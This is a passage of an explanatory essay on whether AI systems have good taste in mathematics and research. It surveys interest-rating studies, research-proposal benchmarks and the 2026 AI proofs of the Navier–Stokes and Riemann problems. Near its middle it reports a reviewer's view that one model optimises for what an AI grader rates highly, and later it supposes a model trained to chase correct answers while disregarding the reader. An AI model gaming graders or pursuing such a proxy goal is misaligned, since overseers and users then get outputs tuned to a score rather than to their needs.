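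Gowers suggested in August that language models may succeed without a good mathematician's "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere, because they know a great deal of mathematics and can try one idea after another until they get lucky. In his own sessions, he found that ChatGPT lacked this nose. It often reported that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He pointed out that published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models see few examples of a bad direction.

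When Gowers wrote this, nearly all of the most famous AI results were examples or counterexamples, and a wide search is a good way to find some kinds of example. The November proofs don't fit that pattern, but they still might not satisfy him, because his test concerns the method. He wanted a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. That solution used a method utterly different from anything he had thought of trying. He warned that even if an AI system produced such a proof, the idea might have been somewhere in its training data.

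A system could hardly prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis by trying every possible step, so today's systems must have some ability to discard bad ones. Gowers was right to that extent. But judging whether a step will help to prove the hypothesis is different from judging whether the hypothesis is worth proving. Many useful steps are tedious estimates that nobody would read for their own sake. The proof is also no evidence that a system can choose a good problem, because mathematicians had wanted this one solved since the nineteenth century.

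The ability to discard bad steps also doesn't have to resemble human taste. Gowers's group in Cambridge hoped to get computers to prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he acknowledged that language models clearly can now prove such theorems without the group's insights.

Gowers also planned to argue in 2022 that a statement's interest depends on objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, which would mean computers could learn to recognise interesting statements. Gangloff's results support this, since features such as proof length and the range of subfields a theorem draws on predict fairly well which theorems people will single out.

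### Predicting a judgement and making it

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks that some of the job will always belong to people. For decades, he writes in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), mathematicians could settle most questions of value by asking whether a result helped towards an established goal or got past a notoriously hard barrier. Now that machines can get past technical barriers on demand, mathematicians have to decide openly what counts as good research.

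Braverman argues that moving the goalposts, which outsiders may accuse mathematicians of doing, is part of their job. Most theorems have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value people assign them. He compares this to appraising gold: if someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating. He welcomes AI's help in exploring and evaluating mathematics, but insists that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". He means this as a point of principle, so a more capable machine wouldn't change it.

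This view is compatible with Gowers's, though it may sound like the opposite. Suppose a committee awards a prize each year for the most interesting new theorem, and a program correctly predicts the winner twenty years in a row. The program has learned a great deal about the committee's taste, but the committee has still awarded every prize. If the committee chooses a different theorem from the one the program predicts in the twenty-first year, the program has made a mistake. People might complain about the committee's choice, but nobody would overturn it just because the program had predicted another theorem.

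Predicting what a group of people will find interesting is a skill, and a system that does it badly has a capability gap that more data or better training might close. But training can't give a program the authority to decide what is interesting. Only the people who hold that authority can grant it, for instance by a rule that the program's choice automatically wins, and they could also repeal the rule. So number theorists can decide what interests them, and a system that offers them a digit puzzle can still have failed to learn something.

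A machine can also gain authority without anyone deciding to give it any. Suppose the committee receives ten thousand theorems and reads only the fifty the program ranks highest. The other 9,950 can't win, however much the committee might have liked them. Over time, its members may also come to prefer the sort of theorem they keep seeing, which would make the program's predictions partly self-fulfilling.

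Braverman's argument also allows that a machine could know more than mathematicians about some things that matter to them. In a comment on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, Peter Woit's blog post about the symposium where Gowers spoke, Peter Shor proposed a test of good taste. Sometimes a theorem from one area turns out to be exactly the tool another area needs, and Shor called this almost the only sure sign that a line of research was worthwhile. A machine with a wide knowledge of mathematics might predict better than any committee which theorems will be useful in this way, but the committee would still have to decide how much weight to give usefulness relative to, say, beauty.

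### Whose taste, and when?

"What matters to us" also depends on who "we" are. Gowers describes a spectrum from mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who work on problems in order to gain understanding. Henry Cohn, in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), is firmly at the understanding end and holds that answers are not the goal of academic mathematics. Bessis agrees with Thurston but admits that mathematicians don't all see their subject the same way. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, András Juhász of Oxford argues that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries.

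Despite these differences, mathematicians seem to agree quite well about which theorems stand out. Gangloff studied three ways people mark out theorems in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean: contributors list a file's main results, curators compile lists of important theorems, and the community gives some theorems names. He fitted one formula to all three and compared it with formulas adjusted for each. The common formula kept between 91% and 99% of the adjusted formulas' advantage over chance. He found no measurable differences in taste between subfields such as algebra and probability. In a separate collection of research papers, individual authors' tastes did differ measurably, but the differences were small compared with what the authors shared.

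Those figures do not settle the argument about AI proofs. A mathematician who cares most about solving problems and one who cares most about concepts can pick out the same theorem for different reasons. Their disagreement is hard to see as long as most good solutions also bring understanding. But if an AI proves a famous conjecture in a way that nobody can follow, the first may be delighted and the second may feel cheated. A formula that matched both mathematicians' judgments of older theorems won't predict this disagreement.

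Tastes also change. Barak notes that sixteenth-century Italian mathematicians won jobs in equation-solving duels and kept their formulas secret to keep winning. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* reports that Isaac Newton considered geometry essential to understanding and found algebraic methods "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea". Algebra later became central to mathematics. Optimization, the search for the best solution to a problem, was once more central to pure mathematics, but it came to belong mainly to applied mathematics after computers made much of it routine in the mid-twentieth century.

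The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh expects the same to happen with AI, because mathematicians tend to value problems less as they get easier to solve. But computers can also make dull things interesting. In a project that Terence Tao launched in 2024, more than fifty people used computers and pen and paper to work through 22 million possible implications between simple algebraic laws. Tao called each law "a boring object" on its own, but mapping which laws imply which others led to questions that hardly anyone would otherwise have thought worth asking.

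The taste an AI learns from the past can go out of date, because people's taste changes and the AI's own success helps change it. An AI trained on the theorems people admired in 2025 would learn that they prize solutions to famous open problems. Once it has solved a few hundred of those problems, people may no longer prize the solutions.

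## How well do AI systems judge what people find interesting?

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI systems share people's taste by having 12 language models and two groups of people rate the same maths problems. One group was 63 online participants with some college mathematics who had answered a call for people who find maths problems interesting. The other was 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age problem solvers.

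Each online participant saw ten problems, thought about each for at least a minute, and rated its interest and difficulty from 0 to 100. Most of the problems came from American school contests. One asks for the value of 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101, which looks tedious but simplifies to 1,000,001 − 999,999. The researchers wrote a variant of each contest problem, in this case with longer numbers and the same answer. They also added two control questions, for a total of 18 problems. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and they discarded the ratings of anyone who rated its interest above 90.

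Each model rated the same problems 20 times. Mishra and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², which is the share of the variation in people's averages that a model's averages can account for. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so the researchers also split the participants into random halves and compared those, which gave an R² of 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average rating about as well as one group of people predicts another's. (A model can score above 0.72 because the average of all the participants is less noisy than the average of half of them.)

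The models did well, but the test used 18 school-level problems, and some of their success could come from just recognising that a problem like 28 + 13 is dull. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the human participants were research mathematicians.

### Averages and disagreements

Suppose half of a group rates a digit puzzle 20 and the other half rates it 80, while a model rates it 50 every time. Both averages are 50, but nobody in the group agrees with the model. To detect such differences, Mishra and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change, in points, needed to turn one set of ratings into the other. Here, every rating has to move 30 points, so the distance is 30.

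The table gives this distance for some of the models. It also gives the R² between each model's own ratings of interest and difficulty.

| | Distance from people's ratings | R² between interest and difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.5 (one half against the other) | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 235B Thinking | 19.8 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 21.1 | 0.62 |
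| GPT-5 | 21.2 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 235B Instruct | 21.3 | 0.86 |
| o3 | 21.9 | 0.96 |

Only Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, came close to the human figure. The others typically gave a much narrower range of ratings than people did. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) similarly found that language models propose a much narrower range of research ideas than human researchers do.

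The distances don't show that the models can't predict how much people disagree. Each model had to rate how interesting a problem was, not predict how 63 different people would rate it. A person who answered the same question 20 times would probably give a narrow range of ratings too. Testing whether a model can predict the disagreement would require asking it for the spread of people's ratings.

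Mishra and colleagues could imitate the spread of human ratings by pooling several models. The best pool combined three Mistral models with OpenAI's o3. Its distance from the human ratings was 9.1, about the same as the distance between two halves of the human sample. Pooling GPT-5 with o3 hardly helped, because the two gave similar ratings. The researchers recommend using several models together in systems that choose problems for people. This seems sensible, though a pool can reproduce the range of people's opinions even if none of its models can explain why people differ.

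### Interest, difficulty and reasons

Ratings of interest and difficulty were much more closely related for the models than for people. For the average participant, difficulty ratings accounted for about 47% of the variation in interest ratings. For the reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, the figure was 90% or more. Only two of the 12 models, Mistral 7B and Llama 4 Scout, were below 80%. Noise may explain some of the difference between people and models, since each person rated a problem only once while each model rated it many times. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because Mistral 7B had a lower figure than most models despite rating each problem as many times as they did.

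A system that equates interest with difficulty would undervalue an easy problem with a neat trick and overvalue a long calculation that teaches nobody anything.

The Olympiad competitors' answers suggest why difficulty is a poor substitute for interestingness. Their most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution was elegant, and that the solution needed no sophisticated techniques. Both easy and very hard problems can have all of these qualities.

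The researchers also asked the competitors how important 11 such factors were in general. For every factor, the answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". The researchers then asked each model the same questions 50 times, and most models used only one or two of the possible answers for each factor. The exceptions were again Mistral models, this time Mistral 7B and Mistral 24B. The study couldn't compare people and models on individual Olympiad problems, because most had only one or two human ratings.

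### Problems written by models

Inventing problems is a different skill from judging them. Mishra and colleagues had Mistral 7B, Qwen 235B Thinking and o3 write 30 contest problems each, and discarded 12 that had no valid answer. Thirty new participants then rated 24 of the remaining problems without knowing that AI had written them.

The average rating was about 60 out of 100, with no significant difference between the three models. This shows that people can enjoy problems written by AI, but not that they enjoy them as much as problems written by people, since the participants had no human-written problems for comparison.

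The problem with the highest rating, 82.6, was to count the four-digit numbers whose first and third digits have the same sum as their second and fourth. A number theorist might find this puzzle as arbitrary as the theorem about 8712 and 9801. The problem with the lowest rating, 43.5, was also about digits. It was to find the fifteenth number in a list of the positive integers whose digits add up to 10. A model that had learned only that this audience likes digit puzzles would have badly mispredicted one of the two ratings.

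The models predicted these ratings poorly. The best one had a correlation of only 0.34 with people, which could easily be chance with so few problems. The models that had best matched people on human-written problems did no better than the rest. So there is no sign that whatever Mistral 7B had learned about people's taste in contest problems carried over to slightly different problems.

### Why did a small model come closest?

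Mistral 7B was not strong at math; it wrote all 12 of the invalid problems. If models that are better at math are no better at judging interest, then making models more capable may not close the gap, which raises the question of whether training causes the gap.

Randomness may be part of the explanation. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Mistral 7B's distance of 12.4 was at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.3, where its answers varied less, the distance rose to 19.0, and two other models came closer to people. Random variation can make a model's ratings look more like those of a group of people, even if it has nothing to do with the reasons people disagree. But it wouldn't help a model get the averages right, and the Mistral models did best on those too.

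Training a model to solve hard problems may also make it a worse judge of interest. A model rewarded for correct answers benefits from recognising hard problems and spending longer on them, but not from knowing whether people would enjoy them. Such a model might learn to use difficulty as a proxy for interest. This would explain the very close link between the two in reasoning models. It also fits the finding that most of the Mistral models predicted people's ratings of interest well but their ratings of difficulty badly.

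But the evidence for this is weak, because the 12 models differ in size, age and training data, any of which could be responsible. The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Qwen 235B, one built to reason at length and the other to answer directly. The reasoning version's ratings were slightly closer to people's, and its link between interest and difficulty was only slightly stronger. Neither difference suggests that training for reasoning does much harm. A better test would be to give one model the same problems before and after training it on hard mathematics.

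A weak model also did best in a test of research ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that people in those areas published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the papers only 18% as closely as the papers matched one another. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, came closest.

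Yet Llama 4 Scout, whose ideas most resembled what people went on to do, got the lowest ratings from reviewers who didn't know the source of each proposal. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched hardly any human ideas, but the reviewers scored its proposals about as highly as the human papers for soundness and higher for contribution. So it's hard to treat resemblance to human ideas as a measure of good taste, at least when comparing models. However, Zhong and colleagues found that proposals with no human counterpart seemed less likely to succeed than those with one, so most of the unusual ideas were probably not good ones that people had overlooked. They didn't test the strongest models of 2026.

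Strong models can still misjudge what people want. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty telling what its user wanted it to do. He had thought "those days were behind us". He also found the model very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which suggests that some of its failures may come from its aims rather than from ignorance. This is one reviewer's judgement, although he reports that most feedback from other users was also negative.

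### Judging research proposals

A researcher has to decide which project deserves months of work before anyone knows how it will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict what experienced researchers think of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 to 5.

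When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. Discussion helped much only for preferences that researchers reported with strong confidence afterward, where agreement rose to 68%.

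For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. They estimate that another experienced researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. This is approximate because in many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals, so they combined different people's scores. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

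The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, luck can easily shift a score by ten percentage points, so this is only just better than guessing. Almost all the other models did no better than chance.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change the probability a model gave one of them by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to focus on this.

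This second mistake mattered most in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, but its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on these pairs. If the pattern holds over a larger sample, Fable 5 can tell the two proposals apart but judges them by the wrong standard, which may be easier to fix than an inability to distinguish them.

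More thought also helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A commenter on *TASTE*'s forum post objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had much time to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little and could not search the web. The test may measure first impressions more than considered judgement.

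### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, a test published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. This result seems to contradict TASTE.

Jaffe and Sherburn set eight problems in AI research, on topics such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. A model described an experiment, and a separate AI assistant wrote the code, ran it and reported the result. The model then used the result to design its next experiment. They recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same AI assistant, at least two to each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

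Efficiency was measured by computing time. If the best expert needs 40 hours on a graphics processor to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The two tests measure different skills. Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing interesting problems as part of research taste, but they deliberately tested only how well a model investigates a problem someone else chose. Their models also had a number to improve and could learn from each experiment. In TASTE, a model had to judge a proposal without trying anything, and the right answer was whatever a researcher had preferred. A model would therefore have lost a point for favouring a good proposal that the researcher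 disliked.

Claude Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE but was about as efficient as the best experts on four of the TasteVal problems. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated those four problems without telling the model how they would score its work, its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how the scoring worked. But one would expect such a drop if part of the models' success came from having a clear target.

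Even with a clear target, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model check 540 of the solutions for originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so this result reflects the problems, or the time available, as much as it reflects the AI models' abilities.

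In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested both skills at once by asking 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a convincing way to answer it. They gave the models summaries of 22 papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, as examples of good taste. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which.

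Graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models that Anthropic and OpenAI released from January 2026 onward beat him on design. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events happen to separate cause from coincidence. But the graders still thought that most models' questions would teach them less about American politics than Snyder's.

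The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that models are better at answering questions than at choosing them. Hall and Myers suggest that models may lack a sense of what matters in politics, or that in a field like theirs the quality of a question may not be definite enough to learn. They also wonder whether people value a question partly because a person thought of it. If so, a model could propose the same question as Snyder and get a lower score from anyone who knew where it came from. That could explain these results only if the graders guessed which proposals came from AI.

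Disagreement among graders also limits what a better model could achieve. If two political scientists agree about questions no more often than chance, no model can agree with both of them most of the time. TASTE avoided this problem by keeping only pairs where people were likely to agree, which meant discarding most of its comparisons. A model that fails to predict a particular person's taste might therefore not be missing anything that other experts know.

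### What mathematicians report

Mathematicians who work with these models have noticed a similar gap between the models' ability to solve problems and their ability to decide what matters. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers called the results "extraordinarily impressive". He had not necessarily expected to see one of the problems, about how quickly certain patterns become unavoidable in large networks, solved in his lifetime. But he doubted that models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics, because they work so much faster than people that he would then have expected many more results.

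Gowers also expected his assessment to go out of date quickly, and by October there were many more results. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes a flood of potentially correct results that leaves mathematicians with an enormous amount of work to find the useful ones, connect them to each other and explain them. Producing many theorems therefore doesn't show that models have acquired the judgement Gowers thought they lacked.

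Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, uses language models a lot, to find references, suggest approaches, look for counterexamples and try to prove things. He often gives one model's argument to two or three others and asks them to find the mistake, then reads it critically himself. The models' objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as confirmation, because they tend to make the same errors.

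Idrissi is much less impressed by how the models write. They can spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing, so each paragraph looks reasonable but the text as a whole lacks direction. In his own use, he has seen little evidence that they can build a theory or decide which results a paper should be organised around. To do that, a writer has to know which of a dozen correct statements the reader will care about. His complaint covers only the models he used in one field, but it concerns research mathematics, which Mishra and colleagues' study could not test because it used contest problems.

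## What do the AI proofs of 2026 show about judgement and goals?

The famous AI proofs of 2026 are a much bigger test than contest problems and research proposals, and mathematicians both admired them and complained about them. The complaints don't always point to a fault in the system that found the proof. People chose the problem, wrote the request and decided when to publish, and any of these choices can make a correct theorem disappoint its readers.

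### The unit distance conjecture

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one centimetre apart. A square grid of 100 by 100 points, spaced a centimetre apart, has 10,000 points and 19,800 such pairs, or nearly two per point. Other arrangements have more pairs per point. Erdős conjectured that as the number of points *n* grows, the largest possible number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, even one as small as *n*^0.001. The model proved that for some fixed power, there are larger and larger arrangements with more pairs per point than that power of *n*.

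The disproof leaves hardly any shortfall to explain. Erdős had chosen the question and OpenAI gave it to the model, so the model didn't have to judge whether it was interesting. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, so people could follow it. The disproof by itself doesn't establish how fast the number of pairs can grow, but that is a further question and doesn't make the answer defective.

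According to Pagel's *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026), mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Such expectations save time when they are right, because someone who believes a conjecture will try to prove it and won't spend years looking for a counterexample. But if the conjecture is false, that person will be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. A system that can try both approaches with little effort has less need to judge in advance which will succeed.

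Elegance can mislead people in a similar way. In a lecture reported in *Beauty Is a Trap?*, Nikhil Srivastava, the mathematician who was "repulsed" by a correct AI proof, also described an AI solution he liked better, to another Erdős problem. That problem has two obvious starting points. People are drawn to the one that begins with neat tricks, but the successful proof took the other and worked through the details. In both cases, once somebody had told it what to work on, an AI system seems to have managed without a human sense of what is promising, or even benefited from lacking it.

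### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's law, force equals mass times acceleration, applied to each bit of fluid. The second is the condition that the fluid keeps its volume. The famous question is whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

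The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution. The official problem statement, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), asks for a proof of any one of four claims. Claim A is that with no outside force, every suitable smooth flow in infinite space stays smooth for ever. Claim C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force that fades over time, no smooth solution lasts for ever. Claims B and D are the corresponding claims for flows that repeat in space. Fefferman offers the choice to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

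OpenAI proved both C and D. In its proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force drives it to a blowup, though its total energy stays finite. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes the company's account, which says that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. Separate groups of agents worked on the smoothness claims and the breakdown claims, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start, having exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work used roughly 10,000 agents and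 cost millions of dollars.

According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI adopted the outside-force approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, which OpenAI denies having seen.

Claim C explicitly allows a force, but some coverage dismissed the result because of it. Park wrongly wrote in *OpenAI’s 10,000-Agent Navier-Stokes Claim Solves the Wrong Problem* that this version doesn't qualify for the prize. OpenAI has said that it won't claim the money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) said that, if the proof held up, it would be by far the most important one an AI model had found.

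Still, many people cared more about whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Whoever proves claim C can design the force, so the blowup may come more from the force than from the fluid. An unforced blowup is also a stronger result. Zero is a smooth force, so a suitable unforced blowup would prove C and also disprove A, while a forced blowup leaves A undecided.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that an unforced blowup does happen. They had a great deal of help from AI, and there is a Lean version of the proof. Tao (2026) outlines their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a computer to build an approximate flow that keeps reproducing its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

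To see why such a flow blows up, suppose a swirl turns into a copy of itself at half the size. Under the Navier–Stokes equations, the smaller copy moves twice as fast and halves again in a quarter of the time. If the first halving takes one second, the second takes a quarter of a second and the third a sixteenth. Infinitely many halvings fit into one and a third seconds, so the speed grows without limit in that time.

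Tao calls their paper "technically human-readable" and its strategy broadly clear, though it still needs to be written up properly. So in November readers had the version they preferred, but not yet a full explanation of why it was true.

It would be odd to blame OpenAI's agents for not delivering this in September. The agents had no need to exploit a loophole, because the people who set the problem deliberately allowed a force. There is also no sign that the agents misunderstood what mathematicians like. The company asked for a solution to a prize problem and its agents found one, so anyone who wanted the unforced version has a complaint about the request. The request was reasonable, but it was still a proxy. Fefferman ended the official statement by predicting that a solution would probably need "some deep, new ideas", but none of the four claims requires the solver to supply any.

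The ideas behind a solution mattered more than usual here, because a yes or no answer had little practical value. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and forecasters know from experience what their fluid simulations can and can't do, so a theoretical blowup would not radically change how anyone models the weather. He was afraid that a mainly AI-generated solution would contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. That might happen because the first person to solve a famous problem gets the credit, which leaves less reward for going back to find out why the solution works. If so, the harm comes from how people reward mathematicians and from a company's decision to solve the problem first, not from how well the agents understand mathematics.

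### Hundreds of results at once

In October, OpenAI released 377 results together. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). The questions were not the model's own. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, an essay about a later proof, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede describe the results as solutions to "otherwise longstanding open questions".

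Pagel writes that just under half of the hundreds of results OpenAI released during the year came with Lean proofs. Lean has verified those results, but people have to check the arguments for the others themselves, and Pagel finds the results mostly unintelligible to humans. Mathematicians also objected to how the results were released. Other experts customarily examine a proof before anyone announces a breakthrough, and De Toffoli and Duede report a widespread feeling that the AI companies had disregarded this custom. In June an interdisciplinary group had published the Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines for AI in mathematics that asks people to follow the principles of open science, and many thought the companies had ignored it.

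The model didn't choose to publish everything on one day. It received 377 prompts to solve problems, but none to judge whether a solution was worth reading or which solutions to read first. OpenAI could have had the model rank the results, or paid mathematicians to pick out twenty and explain them properly. The model might have turned out to be bad at ranking, but its failure to select results doesn't show bad taste, because nobody asked it to select any.

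Responsibility for the unreadable writing is harder to assign, because three different causes would produce the same result. If OpenAI asked for clear explanations, the model has a capability gap. Idrissi found that models bury the key point of an argument even when he works with them closely, which suggests that they lack a skill. If OpenAI asked only for correct solutions, the model may never have tried to be clear. The third possibility is that training rewarded correct answers so heavily that the model now pursues them and disregards the reader, which would be a wrong goal.

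### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the function ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum has no value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the extended function equals zero only at points whose real part is exactly 1/2. These zeros control how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from the expected number.

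Nobody assigned Alpöge the Riemann hypothesis. He had been drawn to it since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He spent months guiding Anthropic's model Claude, first in a simpler mathematical setting and then in one where he thought two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On 20 November he posted a four-page note and a Lean proof, about 17 million lines long, of the hypothesis and a generalisation of it. There was no paper because the written versions came to more than 250,000 pages.

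Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran the proof through Lean's kernel again and then through a second, independently written kernel. He found no errors, so the hypothesis is proved.

But mathematicians learned little new from this. Almost nobody thought the hypothesis was false, Pagel notes, and computers had confirmed it for the first 12 trillion relevant cases. The 17 million lines almost certainly contain some of the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for, but no one knows where. Tao ranked three November results by how well people had digested them and put this one last, although he thought having at least a human author to ask would help.

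Months of expert guidance did not make this proof any easier to read than one from a single prompt. This was partly because of timing. Alpöge wrote that the date of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. Within two days, Rubinstein had used three AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the argument, though the guide rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. A shortened Lean proof followed on 25 November. With a few more months, Alpöge and Claude might have published a version that a number theorist could begin to read.

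The rest looks like a limit on what anyone could do at the time. No person or AI system had a short explanation, and it isn't certain that one exists. Alpöge asked for a proof and helped to find it, and Claude didn't pursue something other than what he wanted in either respect.

### Is a proof that nobody can follow a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) think that a result like this is not a proof in the full sense. They wrote about the September blowup in *After Math*, but their argument fits the Riemann hypothesis better. They distinguish a logical proof, a chain of deductions that a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can explain to each other and use again. AI can now produce the first without the second. They argue that a genuine proof has to be both, so what OpenAI published was an answer but not yet a solution. They compare it with "42", the computer's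 answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

They call the formal Lean proof of the blowup a genuine and important contribution, though it was a correct proof that mathematicians couldn't read. They also hold that a persuasive argument that fails to establish its conclusion is at least as serious a problem as an unreadable proof. Torres recounts an example from the day of Alpöge's announcement. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written by hand. Mathematicians could read it, but within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it, so it couldn't be relied on.

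Mathematicians, though, constantly rely on results they haven't digested. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians have to trust each other when they borrow tools from outside their own fields, but argue that a proof is still special because a reader could in principle check it without trusting anyone. With 250,000 pages, that would be very hard in practice. In one sense, however, Lean makes independent checking easier, since anyone with enough computing power can repeat what Rubinstein did without having to trust Alpöge.

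When a geometer borrows a theorem from algebra, some algebraist understands it and can explain it if the geometer gets stuck. For the Riemann proof, nobody could do this for the whole proof. This is a real loss, but the theorem is still useful. Mathematicians have spent a century proving statements that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and the conclusions of those statements now hold even if nobody ever reads the proof's 17 million lines.

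Guillen (2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*) agrees with De Toffoli and Duede that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but draws a more cheerful conclusion. Following Thurston, he observes that mathematicians have always had to absorb a solution once it is found, and that doing so makes the next discoveries possible. Because a language model draws on what generations of mathematicians have written, he thinks mathematicians should be proud when it comes up with a good new idea.

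Much of this dispute is about the word "proof". Both sides can accept that the Riemann hypothesis is certainly true and that mathematicians don't yet know why. De Toffoli and Duede's distinction is more useful when applied to what people ask for. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" can mean "make it certain" or "help us to understand it", and until recently nobody had to say which they meant. A system that returns an unreadable proof has done only the first.

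### Who chose the problems?

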